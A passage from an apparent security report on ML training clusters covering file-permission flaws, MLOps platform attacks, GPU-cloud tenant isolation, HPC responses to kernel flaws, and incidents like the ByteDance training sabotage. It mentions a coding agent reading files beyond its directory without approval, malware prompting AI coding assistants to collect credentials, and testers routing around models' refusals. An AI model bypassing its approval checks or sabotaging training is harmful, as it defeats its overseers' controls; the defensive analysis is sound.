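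The job reads a file that every account can change, so every account gains indirect write access, as defined earlier, to `weights.safetensors`. NFS makes this worse because the attacker can run code on any node that mounts the shared directory. If the directory were on a local disk, the attacker would need to run code on the same node as the job.

Mode 0770 can be less dangerous, depending on the group. `trainbot` belongs only to its own group, so a 0770 directory would normally expose nothing. If the administrators had made `research` the main group for `trainbot`, all 40 researchers could have replaced the model.

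OSV's *CVE-2026-4137* (2026) rates the second flaw 7.0 out of 10. The rating describes an attack that requires an ordinary local account and no help from the victim but is difficult to carry out, presumably because the attacker has to make the swap between the download and the loading. According to NVD, the flaw is especially serious on systems such as Databricks, a commercial data platform that turns on NFS by default.

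### ClearML's file server

ClearML, another program for managing experiments, stores models and other results on its file server by default, according to the AI security company HiddenLayer. HiddenLayer's *Improper Auth Leading to Arbitrary Read-Write Access* (2024) reports that this server did not authenticate any requests. Anyone who could connect to it could download, change or delete files, including other people's.

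File permissions can't help in such a case, because the operating system checks only the file server's own account, which needs access to everything the server stores. The file server was responsible for separating ClearML users from one another, but it did nothing to separate them.

ClearML's web page also kept showing the old size and checksum after someone altered a file this way, so a user who checked the page before loading a model would have seen nothing wrong. A checksum helps only if the loading program recalculates it from the file it receives and compares the result with a record that the attacker can't change.

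The attacker had to know a file's full path, which contained a long random identifier. HiddenLayer could find these identifiers for tasks it could see, but not for tasks in other people's workspaces. In *Credentials Stored in Plaintext in MongoDB Instance* (2024), HiddenLayer got around this by using a separate flaw to make a logged-in user's browser invite its researchers into a workspace. They then uploaded a malicious pickle file, which ran on another user's computer when that user opened the result. ClearML used pickle even to record where a result was stored, so a user could run the attacker's code without meaning to load a pickle file.

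CIRCL's database entry *FKIE_CVE-2024-24592* (2024), updated in June 2026, still lists every version of ClearML as affected. Such entries can lag behind a vendor's fixes, so the listing is weak evidence that the flaw remains.

AI coding agents also often enforce their own file restrictions. In September 2026, HiddenLayer reported that Mistral Vibe automatically approved 31 commands without checking which files they touched, so the agent could read files outside its assigned directory without asking for approval. Ordinary permissions should still apply to the account running the agent, but a researcher's account can usually read far more than one project.

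### IBM's attacks on training platforms

In June 2025, Brett Hawkins presented research for IBM X-Force describing seven attack scenarios against MLflow and the cloud services Amazon SageMaker and Azure ML. The attacks start with credentials stolen through phishing or taken from file shares or public code repositories. Hawkins writes that the team had carried out such attacks for clients who hired it to test their security.

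| Stolen access | What the team reached |
|---|---|
| A data scientist's Azure ML login | an MLflow password in a notebook, then the stored models |
| A token for the code repository | a command line on the machine running the training |
| An AWS key with full SageMaker rights | root on a notebook machine |
| An AWS key that could only read | a copy of a stored model |
| An AWS key that could write to storage but only read SageMaker | code running wherever the company deployed the model |
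| A data scientist's Azure access token | the same, on Azure ML |

The repository attack closely resembles the problem with `loader.py`. The team changed a project file, and an automated job fetched the new version and ran it. The storage-key attack is more surprising because the key gave no right to change anything in SageMaker. SageMaker's model registry pointed to files in Amazon's storage service, and the team used the key to replace a pickle file there. Restricting access to the registry doesn't protect a model if the files it points to have looser rules.

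The root access came from a feature that runs a start-up script as root for anyone with sufficient SageMaker rights. None of the listed steps inside the training platforms relied on a flaw in Linux. An earlier companion paper, IBM's *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, used a compromised Azure ML account to poison training data and copy datasets. It also mentions a flaw that left readable credentials in Azure storage, which Nitesh Surana of Trend Micro found.

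Many of Hawkins's proposed fixes would suit any sensitive system. Hawkins recommends that staff have a separate account for training systems and use a second login factor, that access tokens expire, and that notebooks run without root and contain no passwords. The recommendations most directly relevant to the attack with the storage key are to restrict the storage behind the registry and to verify that model files haven't changed.

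The research includes searches that administrators can run on their logs. One flags an account that lists, downloads and then replaces SageMaker models from the same address within 24 hours. It will also flag some legitimate users, and it might miss an intruder who takes longer than 24 hours.

### How common these flaws are

A published flaw proves that an attacker can exploit some version of a program with certain settings, but it doesn't show how many clusters run that version with those settings. Of the studies here, only HiddenLayer's includes a count. A search engine for internet-connected devices returned 179 results for ClearML, and 19% of the servers that HiddenLayer could reach let anyone use the web page without logging in. That is at most about 34 servers exposed to the internet in early 2024, and they weren't necessarily part of training clusters. Such a search doesn't find servers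 inside company networks.

The MLflow entries list the affected versions but not how many sites had them on shared storage. IBM's attacks succeeded at companies that had asked for a test, and Hawkins doesn't report how often similar attempts failed. The evidence of widespread use is strongest for AUTH_SYS, which is the Linux default and which Myklebust and Lever describe as common, as does Noveck. Still, the danger to a particular cluster depends on who can become root on its nodes and which accounts own its files.

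## Observations of rented clusters and university supercomputers

Between April and July 2026, SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters from 25 providers in depth for ClusterMAX, its rating of companies that rent out AI chips. Many of these companies are "neoclouds", newer firms that do little else. Nanos and colleagues published the security findings at the end of August.

### How SemiAnalysis tested the clusters

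A customer of such a provider often starts with more power than a user-level attacker. Many providers hand over whole machines with root access, so file permissions on those machines don't restrict the customer. Other tenants depend on the barriers the provider puts between customers, such as separate hardware, virtual machines, network rules and checks on the storage servers. The audit mostly tested these barriers.

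The testers worked from the customer's side. They ran a program that compares a cluster's drivers, container software and firmware with the oldest versions that have no known serious flaw, and looked for configuration mistakes. They also interviewed providers and customers about parts of the design that a tenant can't see. They used only weaknesses that were already public, some for more than three years.

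The testers built working demonstrations of several of these weaknesses. The leading AI companies' models refused much of this work, so the testers wrote most of the code by hand or with open-weight models, as an attacker could have done.

SemiAnalysis told every provider what it had found and how to fix it, and set a 90-day limit, which no provider exceeded. In each case, the provider confirmed the fix in writing or the testers checked it themselves. When a provider was slow or hostile, SemiAnalysis told that provider's customers and investors.

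### Weak separation between tenants

Two of the findings directly concern storage. Some storage servers did not correctly enforce which tenant could use which volume, a section of storage that the provider assigns to a tenant. The testers also found storage that tenants could reach through the shared physical network. Providers commonly run a virtual network for each tenant on top of the physical one, and tenants should reach storage only through that virtual network.

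Either mistake would be dangerous with basic NFS, because a tenant with root on a rented machine could pose as any user. Only the volume rules and the network would then block access to other customers' files. Nanos and colleagues list both mistakes among the ways they could see metadata about other tenants, but they don't describe using either one to open anyone's datasets or weights.

At one provider, the testers' monitoring dashboard showed their own four nodes and, by mistake, another customer's machine. They then found that the dashboard's access key could read every tenant's logs and measurements, because the provider separated tenants only on the display. The key gave no access to files, but the data included disk use by directory and Slurm project names, which would help an intruder decide where to look. The tenants included banks, research institutions and a national intelligence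 agency.

The tests of the NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw at several providers went no further than root on a virtual machine. The summary by Nanos and colleagues also mentions breaking out of virtual machines, but they describe no such case, so their evidence against containers is much stronger. Virtual machines have flaws too. UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* (2026) includes Januscape, which became public on 7 July and allows an escape from KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux.

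Much of the software was old. One provider with a low rating failed all four version checks in one comparison, which covered CUDA, Docker, the program that starts containers, and the network cards' firmware. Its version of Docker had a flaw that could let a malicious container run code as root on the host. Microsoft's Azure, which has a high rating, passed some checks but used an outdated NVIDIA driver in both environments tested. Version checks can raise false alarms because suppliers sometimes add a fix to an older version. The container test avoids this problem because it ran the attack.

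Only a handful of the providers had an automated system for following security bulletins. The others mostly patched once a month or less often.

### Running code in another tenant

In the most serious finding, the testers could see the names and labels of other tenants' Kubernetes resources from their own account. Kubernetes starts and manages containers across many machines. The provider used vCluster, software that gives each tenant what looks like a separate Kubernetes system, but the tenants' containers still ran on the same machines.

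The testers then found three more mistakes. All the software was at least two years out of date. The rule that should block network traffic between tenants by default did not work properly. The kubelet, the program that starts containers on each node, was reachable from the public internet. Together, these mistakes gave the testers three possible ways to obtain another tenant's credentials and run code in that tenant's environment.

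They built one of these attacks in an afternoon. It ran code in a second tenant that the provider had set up as the victim. The real tenants on the same infrastructure included a company that sold public access to open AI models. An intruder in that company's tenant could have read customers' prompts and perhaps changed the answers. If a customer used an AI agent that runs commands without asking, a changed answer could also have caused the agent to run code on the customer's computer.

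File permissions would do little against this kind of attack, because the intruder's code runs with the rights of the victim's program.

The company behind vCluster replied in *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026), confirming the findings and blaming the provider's configuration. The provider had used "shared nodes", which give tenants separate controls but let their programs run on the same machines. For customers who don't trust one another, vCluster's documentation recommends "private nodes", where each tenant has its own machines, though these still need separate networks.

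That is a fair defence of the product, but it also shows how easily an operator can confuse the two kinds of separation. vCluster says private nodes, the recommended option, became generally available in August 2025. If the provider's copy of vCluster was as old as the rest of its software, the provider would have had to upgrade to use them. It eventually upgraded, after the testers had followed up several times over a few months.

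### Network partition keys

Many training clusters connect their nodes with InfiniBand, a fast network that GPUs use to exchange results during training. InfiniBand divides a network into partitions. Each connection point, or port, holds a list of partition keys, and every ordinary data packet carries one key. The receiving port discards a packet whose key doesn't match any on its list.

A port can be a full or a limited member of a partition. Two limited members can't communicate with each other, but each can communicate with a full member. This lets a provider keep tenants in a common default partition as limited members, so they can reach the network's management service but not one another.

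One provider had created a separate partition for the testers but left the default one active. It had also misconfigured the key that protects sensitive operations in the network's central directory. A standard query to that directory returned 532 host names and endpoints, including those of other customers' machines and the provider's internal partitions. The testers stopped and told the provider to remove the default key and change the misconfigured one.

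At another provider, the testers' four nodes were full members of both their own partition and the default one, which contained every node on the network. The testers could find 80 nodes but could not get their own four to exchange test messages. The provider had not set the key that stops an unauthorised machine from reconfiguring network devices. It said it had rushed to hand over the machines before finishing its usual checks.

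At least one of these cases seems to predate the 2026 tests. The finding about visible endpoints at one provider came from a November 2025 test, and the provider said it had fixed the keys by the end of that year. Nanos and colleagues say that the provider's marketing team asked them twice in April 2026 to remove or rephrase a published sentence about the endpoints.

File listings don't show whether a partition key is wrong. On the example cluster, all permissions could be correct while a wrong key gave a stranger's machine a network path to the storage servers. If those servers accepted the machine's address and used basic NFS, the stranger could send requests under `trainbot`'s user ID number. The audit doesn't establish that this would have worked at either provider, because the testers saw names and endpoints but no files, and a server can refuse a machine that can reach it.

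### Network cards with their own operating system

NVIDIA's BlueField cards connect a machine to the network, and each contains a small computer with its own processor, memory, copy of Linux and management port. NVIDIA's reference design for AI clusters includes these cards. Providers often use them to run firewalls and keep tenants' networks separate, because a customer with root access could switch off any firewall on the host itself.

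This works only if the customer can't control the card. The card's default mode treats the host's administrator as trusted and keeps a private link to the host, called RShim. That may be reasonable in a company's own data centre, but on a rented machine the administrator is often the customer. A customer with root on the host can use the link to install a new operating system on the card.

Nanos and colleagues looked for the link at only a few providers and found it on at least one host. They don't report changing the software on any card.

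A customer's changes to a network card can remain when the machine is rented to someone else. Providers commonly reinstall the operating system on the machine's disk between customers, but the card stores its own firmware and Linux system, which the reinstall does not change. The next customer could have a clean kernel and correct file permissions while their network traffic passes through an altered card.

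On many clusters, that traffic includes training data from shared storage. An altered card could in principle copy or change the data after the storage server had checked the request. Encryption between the storage server and the host would prevent this if the host, rather than the card, did the encrypting. Providers can also switch the card to a mode that closes the link, and reinstall the card's software between customers.

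### How much weight the audit can bear

SemiAnalysis sells research about this market, and its article promotes its rating and its testing program, so it gains from alarming results. The article does not name the providers in its worst cases, which protects their customers but prevents anyone else from checking most of the claims. vCluster also has a product to sell, but its reply confirmed a finding that embarrassed one of its users, which it had little reason to do unless the finding was true.

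The 25 providers were not a random sample, and they knew that the clusters they supplied would be inspected for a rating. Some may have prepared more carefully than they would for an ordinary customer, while others may have hurried, as one provider admitted. Nanos and colleagues don't say how many of the 32 clusters had each fault. Their audit is good evidence that these mistakes occur at commercial providers, but it can't support an estimate of how often.

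It is also less informative about the largest training runs. According to Nanos and colleagues, the leading AI companies rent whole physical machines, trust as little as possible by default, and generally allow the provider only to read information from its systems. A company with a cluster to itself isn't exposed to other customers' containers, but it could still receive a network card that a previous customer had altered.

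### How computing centres responded to the Linux flaws

University and national computing centres rely on the kernel more heavily. Hundreds or thousands of researchers share the same machines under ordinary accounts, and on many of these machines the kernel's checks are the main barrier between users. Each time a way to gain root access became public in 2026, staff had to decide whether to let researchers keep using the machines. Many centres faced the same decision within days, so their responses can be compared as a kind of natural experiment.

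The decision was less urgent where users already had root access. ECMWF (2026), the European weather centre, told its cloud customers that Copy Fail posed little practical risk on a virtual machine that outsiders couldn't reach and where all users had root.

In the middle of the night, staff at the NHR@FAU centre in Erlangen, Germany, blocked access to the four clusters running AlmaLinux but kept the two running Ubuntu, another version of Linux, open. *Unscheduled dowtime* (NHR@FAU, 2026) explains that they had a quick workaround for the Ubuntu machines but none for the AlmaLinux ones. Since the same centre was responding to the same flaw, the availability of a workaround explains the difference better than any general attitude to security.

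Elsewhere, centres differed mainly in how they handled jobs that were already running. EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, disabled logins but let jobs continue, according to *Security Incident*, a notice from its computing group, SCITAS. Italy's CINECA stopped every job so that it could restart all its nodes, according to its notice *Access to HPC clusters restored for Galileo100, Pitagora and EFGW* (2026). Its large Leonardo machine reopened early the next morning without its GPU partition, according to *Access restored for Leonardo and DCGP back in production* (2026). Norway's national centre, Sigma2, warned users in *Security incident, copy.fail* (2026) that it might interrupt some jobs.

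Some responses were milder. In Estonia, the University of Tartu warned of interruptions but announced no general closure of logins, according to Pingoru's copy of its status log, *UTHPC incident* (2026). The Ohio Supercomputer Center restarted only its public-facing systems, according to its *Reboot of Public-Facing Systems for Security Fix* (2026). By contrast, CHTC, a computing centre in Wisconsin, shut down all its user-facing servers and ran no jobs (CHTC, 2026).

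More flaws followed. In May, the Hamburg University of Technology (TUHH) closed its cluster for a week and its pools of Linux PCs for longer, after what TUHH's *Linux pools and HPC have been shut down* (2026) calls the third serious flaw in three weeks. The University of Innsbruck needed only about four hours to deal with the Dirty Frag flaw and lost no jobs, according to its *LEO & LCC3* (2026). In June, the Ohio Supercomputer Center (OSC) restarted its compute nodes gradually, without disturbing running jobs. OSC's *Rolling Reboot for Security Fix* (2026) shows that 29 nodes still needed a restart six days later.

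The largest group of closures in these notices came in July. VUB-HPC (2026), a centre in Brussels, closed all access on 3 July because of a flaw it did not name. UW–Madison's tracker gives the same date for Bad Epoll. The University of Geneva suspended access on 7 July, according to its *Current issues on HPC Cluster (2026)*. On 8 July, Orgis (2026), in *Linux*, told a security mailing list about GhostLock, another way to gain root access, and wondered whether administrators should give up trying to keep track.

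NHR@FAU (2026) closed all its systems that day and wrote that many other centres had already done so. Tartu named both Bad Epoll and GhostLock when it closed on 9 July. It reopened logins the next morning and closed them again about two and a half hours later (Pingoru, *UTHPC incident*, 2026). TUHH's machines stayed closed longest, and its *HPC Partially/Fully Shut Down* (2026) partly explains why.

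Tartu and CINECA closed again later that month. UTHPC's *Newly Disclosed Linux kernel Security Incident* names a flaw in XFS, a widely used Linux file system. CINECA did not name the flaw. Its *Leonardo, G100, Pitagora, EFGW back in production* (2026) reports that the fix needed no restart, so jobs continued throughout.

| Centre | Closure or restart began (2026) | Logins | Running jobs | Recovery | Source |
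|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPFL | 30 April | closed | left running | partly reopened the next day | SCITAS |
| Sigma2 | 30 April | restricted | some interruptions possible | about 8 hours | Sigma2 |
| CINECA | 30 April | closed | stopped | three clusters that evening, part of Leonardo the next morning | CINECA |
| CINECA | 22 July | closed | left running | about 23 hours | CINECA |
| VUB | 3 July | closed | mostly left running | reopened 6 July | VUB-HPC |
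| TUHH | 11 May | closed | cluster shut down | 7 days | TUHH |
| TUHH | by 8 July | closed on AlmaLinux 9 | those machines shut down | all nodes back 20 July | TUHH |
| Geneva | 7 July | closed | not stated | planned for the same day | University of Geneva |
| Tartu | 30 April | no general closure announced | interruptions possible | about 7 hours | Pingoru |
| Tartu | 9 July | closed | left running | about 18 hours | Pingoru |
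| Tartu | 23 July | closed | not stated | most services back by midnight | UTHPC |
| Ohio | 30 April | public-facing systems restarted | not stated | not stated | OSC |
| Ohio | 11 June | briefly interrupted | left running | more than 6 days to restart every node | OSC |

Advance warning helped administrators prepare for flaws in Slurm, whereas news of the kernel flaw Dirty Frag got out before they had a patch to install. According to Wickberg's announcement of the corrected Slurm versions, paying customers learned of the Slurm flaws on 19 August, two weeks before the public release of the fixes. The University of California, Davis could therefore schedule its update for the day of the release and stop new jobs from overlapping with it, as its *Emergency Slurm update September 2nd* (2026) describes.

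### Kernel updates that wait for the file system

Before TUHH could reopen its cluster, it needed a corrected kernel and an overdue update to Lustre, the file system that holds its users' working data. Fixed kernels for AlmaLinux 9 were ready to test by 8 July, but the affected machines, which included every GPU node, were not all back until 20 July.

The Lustre client on each compute node is a kernel module, which runs inside the kernel and has to match its internal functions and data structures. Red Hat, whose system AlmaLinux follows closely, tries to keep those internals stable within a minor release such as 9.7, so a Lustre module built for that release will usually still load after a security update. The next minor release can change the kernel enough to break the module.

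Security fixes normally move to the new release too, so an administrator may have to choose between a kernel with a known vulnerability that gives root access and one that can't reach the cluster's main storage.

Dijkstra (2026), in *RHEL 9.8 and 10.2 support*, describes how the University of Groningen narrowly avoided having to wait for Lustre before patching its systems. AlmaLinux had still issued the spring fixes for version 9.7, so the university could patch within a few days. Dijkstra wrote that having to wait for Lustre as well would have been "disastrous", and warned on 4 June that the next flaw would cause great trouble. The Bad Epoll flaw became public a month later.

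Dijkstra was adding to a complaint from David Cohen, an administrator at the Technion in Israel. Cohen had upgraded one machine to version 10.2, and it lost its connection to the storage. He was leaving the 9.7 machines alone because he feared the same would happen to them. Peter Jones of the Lustre Collective answered that ordinary kernel updates within a supported release shouldn't require a new version of Lustre. He added that developers were working to make Lustre part of the main Linux kernel, which would remove the problem in the long run.

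Some centres have built their own kernel software. In July, NHR@FAU produced its own patched kernel for AlmaLinux 9 in about a day and began reopening clusters that afternoon. TUHH was compiling Lustre itself by mid-August. According to TUHH's *HPC Back to Stable Operation* (2026), Lustre had been available only to a limited extent on the AlmaLinux 9 nodes since the last shutdown, and the centre was still waiting for official support for Red Hat 9.8 and 10.2. Both approaches require staff who can build and test kernel software at short notice.

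Temporary workarounds can also break software. In May, NHR@FAU kept its clusters open despite another flaw by restricting a function that lets one program inspect another. The restriction broke a common debugging tool and a command for downloading containers (NHR@FAU, *Temporary software problems on all clusters*, 2026).

### Trust in the separation between users

The centres that closed logins shut out their own authenticated users because they doubted that the kernel would still confine someone with an ordinary account, not because they distrusted passwords or the permissions on particular files. Some acted within hours of learning about a flaw. The centres had relied on the same kernels for years, including versions that already contained Copy Fail.

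Letting jobs run while closing logins is a compromise. It prevents someone who has just read about an exploit, or who has a stolen password, from logging in to try an attack. A job that started before the flaw became public is less likely to contain an attack. But the nodes are still vulnerable, and a running program may be able to fetch new instructions over the network.

VUB went further and let its scheduler start waiting jobs over the weekend. Users could still reach their data through a file-transfer service. If that service also accepted uploads, a user could have changed a program that a waiting job was about to load, so the closure depended partly on users choosing not to do this.

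EPFL took this risk more seriously when it began restoring access to its clusters. Users with jobs on a cluster could not log in to that cluster's entry machines, because the nodes running their jobs were still unpatched. Staff also found 193 private SSH keys in home directories that allowed login to cluster accounts without a password. Anyone who had gained root access could have copied the keys and used them to return after the patch, so the centre disabled them all, according to SCITAS's *Partial Access Restoration* (2026).

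EPFL, Sigma2 and VUB all reported no sign of a break-in, which is reassuring but not conclusive. SCITAS's *Security Update* mentions a complete check of the installed programs, but that check could have missed any changes made only in memory through Copy Fail. An attacker with root access can also edit local logs.

The notices can't be used to estimate how often centres close, because a centre that stayed open had less reason to publish one. The harshness of a response also isn't a measure of trust on its own. CINECA stopped all jobs in April, when the fix required a restart, and let them run in July, when the fix didn't require one. Ohio's slow restart in June dealt with a different flaw from the ones that led Brussels and Tartu to close, and may have reflected a lower estimate of the danger.

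A company training a large model could probably restart its machines with less disruption than a university could. A university cluster runs jobs for many people, some of whom may lose days of work if their jobs stop. A training run that saves checkpoints every few hours, as in the Lablup study, can be stopped just after a save and lose little more than the time needed to bring the nodes back. The company may find it harder to get a corrected kernel that also works with its storage client and drivers.

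## Reports of sabotage, theft and intrusion

Computing centres closed in 2026 because researchers had shown that an ordinary user could become root. Most attackers in published incident reports didn't need such a flaw to begin, because they could get in even when the kernel enforced every permission correctly. Some were employees who misused their work access. Others used stolen accounts, or hid code in a package and waited for someone with useful rights to install it.

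### The ByteDance intern

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with model training. This is the most detailed public case of sabotage inside a training team. The intern has since admitted stopping a colleague's jobs, but he and his former teammates disagree about how long the interference lasted, how it worked and whom it affected.

ByteDance confirmed on 19 October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern, after messages about the dismissal had spread through WeChat groups. According to Wu, a reporter at TechNode, the company said that the intern worked on its commercial technology team and had maliciously interfered with the team's model training. It denied any effect on online services or other commercial projects. It also said that rumours of more than 8,000 GPUs being involved and losses of tens of millions of dollars were exaggerated,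 though Yicai notes that it gave no figure of its own. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, adds that ByteDance denied any harm to its large models. The rest of that headline gives the damage as $10 million, a figure the article attributes to social media posts.

In an internal notice in November, ByteDance accused the intern of altering code to disrupt a research project because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages*. Xu (2024), in *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance for USD1.1 Million Wins Global AI Paper Award*, reports that the notice dated the alleged interference to June and July. ByteDance sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), legal expenses and a public apology. Mo and Goh (2024), reporting for Reuters, named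 him as Tian Keyu. He did not immediately reply to their messages, and ByteDance declined to comment on the lawsuit.

In October, anonymous posters had alleged that he altered the cluster's PyTorch code, including its random seeds, data loader and optimizer, which updates the weights. They also accused him of using checkpoints to gain access to the machines, changing colleagues' weights and stopping their jobs at random. According to a report in the Chinese outlet Jiemian, cited by Wu, he used a flaw in Hugging Face's software to put code into the team's shared models. The danger of pickle files makes this plausible, but ByteDance confirmed only that he had written and altered code.

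### Two versions of the same months

Tian gave his account in a podcast released on 12 October 2026, which Huxiu's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026) summarises. He said that another intern had been taking over colleagues' computing time and stopping their jobs, and that complaints to the team's leader had achieved nothing. He said he therefore had ChatGPT write a program that froze or stopped that intern's jobs, used it about five times in ten days, and never touched anyone else's experiments. In an interview with Bloomberg, reported by iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), he called his actions a "vigilante act".

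Less than 13 hours after the podcast came out, former colleagues published a statement of more than 10,000 Chinese characters. They say the sabotage lasted from March 2024 until the end of July. Huxiu reports that five people vouched for the statement by name. iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) lists three. iFeng checked their backgrounds and found that all three had been interns at ByteDance and two were joint first authors on Goku, the video model at the centre of the dispute. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the new allegations when iFeng published.

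According to the colleagues, the first target was LlamaGen, an image generator trained on fewer than 100 GPUs. They say Tian added random noise to the weights of its text encoder, the model that turns a written prompt into numbers. LlamaGen trained badly until its author downloaded a fresh copy of the encoder from Hugging Face.

The colleagues say that Tian turned to Goku after April and altered the installed PyTorch code so that the damage looked like random faults. One alleged change replaced the fixed random seed with the current time. This can help a saboteur because engineers can no longer replay a failed run to find the cause. The commenter on Gelman's blog had imagined the opposite change, in which a saboteur fixes the seed. Another alleged change made one process occasionally skip a step in which all the machines exchange results, which froze the whole job.

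Large training runs fail often enough to hide this kind of interference for a while. Huxiu cites Meta's Llama 3 training, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. A longer Huxiu article, *双面田柯宇* (2026), reports that Goku was trained on about 100 machines. If each had eight GPUs and faults increase in proportion to the number of GPUs, Meta's rate would mean an interruption roughly every two and a half days. Goku's runs reportedly stopped every day or two at first, which would hardly have seemed suspicious, but later failed within two or three hours, more than 20 times as often as expected.

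Even then, the colleagues say, engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked shifts around the clock for one or two months without suspecting sabotage. They say Tian was in the group chat where they discussed each possible cause, and that he changed his code in response. On 30 July someone found the altered seed inside a container on one machine. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owners had logged in to it. He told the team's leader that he had wanted to study the code. The next day a colleague found a set of numbered scripts in his personal directory.

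### Where ByteDance's controls failed

The colleagues say Tian used `sudo` to replace the installed PyTorch files. If so, file permissions protected those files from ordinary accounts, but his account could become root. It isn't clear whether an administrator had given him that right. Huxiu's longer article calls his login to the machine unauthorised, so other unauthorised users may have been able to log in too. Correct file permissions would have stopped this part of the sabotage only if the team had also restricted who could log in and use `sudo`.

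Permissions would not have blocked the altered text encoder, because LlamaGen used a file that a teammate had supplied. Comparing the file's checksum with that of the public original would have exposed the change.

The colleagues also describe a back door on the shared disk. It ran any text in a certain directory as commands, so anyone who could write to that directory would have gained the rights of the account running the back door. Researchers on the example cluster have the same kind of power through `loader.py`, but it is an unintended result of how the team installs packages.

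Even in Tian's much milder version, he could stop another intern's jobs, and that intern could stop everybody else's. Linux doesn't normally let one ordinary account stop another account's programs, so if that version is right, the interns either shared an account or had more than ordinary rights. Tian says the other intern had administrator rights. An industry insider told Yicai in 2024 that ByteDance had lacked "permission isolation", which would fit either explanation.

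Revoking access did work once the team knew whom to suspect. *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (杨, 2026) quotes Tian as saying that he soon lost access to the whole system, including the company's chat program.

The first court ordered Tian to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his internship pay, according to a ruling Bloomberg reviewed. The court rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan and its demand for an apology. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of pay plus legal costs, so the forfeited pay may be part of that sum. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026.

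A ruling on breach of contract doesn't settle who altered PyTorch. It is fairly certain that Tian deliberately interfered with at least one colleague's training jobs, because both he and ByteDance say so. The people who made the wider allegations worked on the affected projects and signed their accounts, but they also consider themselves his victims. Tian's denials are also open to doubt, because accounts of his response conflict. A company insider told Xu in 2024 that Tian had repeatedly denied the accusation, blamed another intern and gone to the police about defamation, but Tian said in the podcast that he had never denied what he did.

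### A Google engineer who copied files

An employee can steal files with read access alone. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, worked on software for the company's AI data centres and had access to confidential documents about its chips and the systems that connect them. According to US prosecutors, he started copying files in May 2022. He pasted their contents into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF and uploaded them to a personal account. He took more than 1,000 files this way while secretly working with technology companies in China. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

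File permissions could not have stopped him from copying the files, because he was allowed to read them. Once a program has read a file, the file's permissions no longer control where the text goes. Google could have limited the loss by letting each engineer read less, but people who design a data centre need to know a good deal about it.

Ding took documents, which are small and therefore easier to steal unnoticed than model weights. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a model the size of the one in the Lablup study would fill about 204 gigabytes, which is too much to paste into a notes application. But the kernel would not block the copying in either case.

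### Stolen logins at supercomputing centres

An outsider with a researcher's password or key has that researcher's access rights. In May 2020 several supercomputing centres in Britain, Germany and Switzerland, including the Swiss centre that now runs Alps, closed to users after intruders logged in with stolen credentials. Scientists often have accounts at several centres and connect from one to another, so a key stolen at one site may work at the next. Some of the intruders used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. Analysts found a program that gave its user root rights and another that removed traces from the logs.

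File permissions could not prevent the logins, but they should have limited each intruder to one researcher's files. Anyone who could run the root program could bypass them. One security firm suspected that the intruders first gained root access through a kernel flaw published in 2019. If so, a patched kernel would have made the damage much smaller.

Lengau, South Africa's main research supercomputer, was breached at the end of May 2026. According to The Citizen's *Cybersecurity breach forces SA’s supercomputer offline*, users reported performance problems, and the centre that runs the machine shut down its compute nodes after identifying a suspected compromise. Staff reinstalled the affected nodes. The CSIR, the research council responsible for the centre, said that the breach seemed to have affected user credentials and authentication keys, and that it had no evidence of compromised research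 data.

By then Copy Fail had been public for a month, and a cluster without the fix would have been an easy target. But investigators still didn't know how the attackers got in, so the timing may be a coincidence. It is also unclear how the attackers took the keys they reportedly stole. Users normally make a private key readable only by its owner, so an intruder in one ordinary account could take only that person's keys. If the attackers took many people's keys, they probably had root, or the permissions on the home directories were too loose. In the second case, correct permissions would have prevented most of the theft.

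The lack of evidence about research data is only mildly reassuring, because when an intruder reads a researcher's files with the researcher's own key, the access looks much like normal use by that researcher.

### Packages that run as the person who installs them

An attacker who can get a researcher to run malicious code doesn't need to steal a login. In December 2022 someone did this to users of PyTorch's nightly version, a daily build for people who want to test new features. The nightly version depended on a package called torchtriton, which the PyTorch team kept on its own server. The attacker published a different package under the same name on PyPI, the public collection of Python packages, and installers downloaded the public one instead. Schuppli and colleagues warn about this kind of attack, which is called dependency confusion.

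Linux users who installed the nightly version of PyTorch between 25 and 30 December could receive a malicious package that sent their SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from their home directories to the attacker. The regular releases of PyTorch were safe. Other ordinary accounts on a Linux machine usually can't read a user's SSH keys, but the package could because it ran under the user's own account.

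Later attackers took over packages that developers already trusted. In August 2025 someone published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software. The malicious code looked for AI coding assistants on the victim's computer and prompted them to search for files with credentials. The assistants also ran under the victim's account, so they could read whatever the victim could.

In March 2026 attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM, a Python library that many companies use to send requests to language models. The code searched for SSH keys, cloud credentials and Kubernetes secrets. One version ran every time Python started on the machine, even for programs that didn't use LiteLLM. Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies, confirmed that the attack had affected it.

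Correctly working permissions would not have stopped any of these packages from running, but they would have affected how much each could take. On the example cluster, a malicious package in Lena's own directory could read the training data and the checkpoint when she ran it. Under the original layout, it could also edit `train.py`. If the same package were installed in the shared Python environment, it would also reach the final weights through `trainbot`.

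### Re-registered model names

Someone else can take over a model's address in a similar way. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that Hugging Face let people register the names of deleted accounts. Programs usually fetch a model by its author's account name and the model's name. Anyone who registered a deleted account's name could therefore publish a different model at the old address, and programs that still used the address would download it.

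When an author's account is deleted, users can notice because downloads fail until somebody recreates the model. The change is harder to notice when an author moves a model to a new account and then deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so programs keep working and their owners have no reason to update the address. If someone else then registers the old name, the redirection stops and the programs receive the new owner's model.

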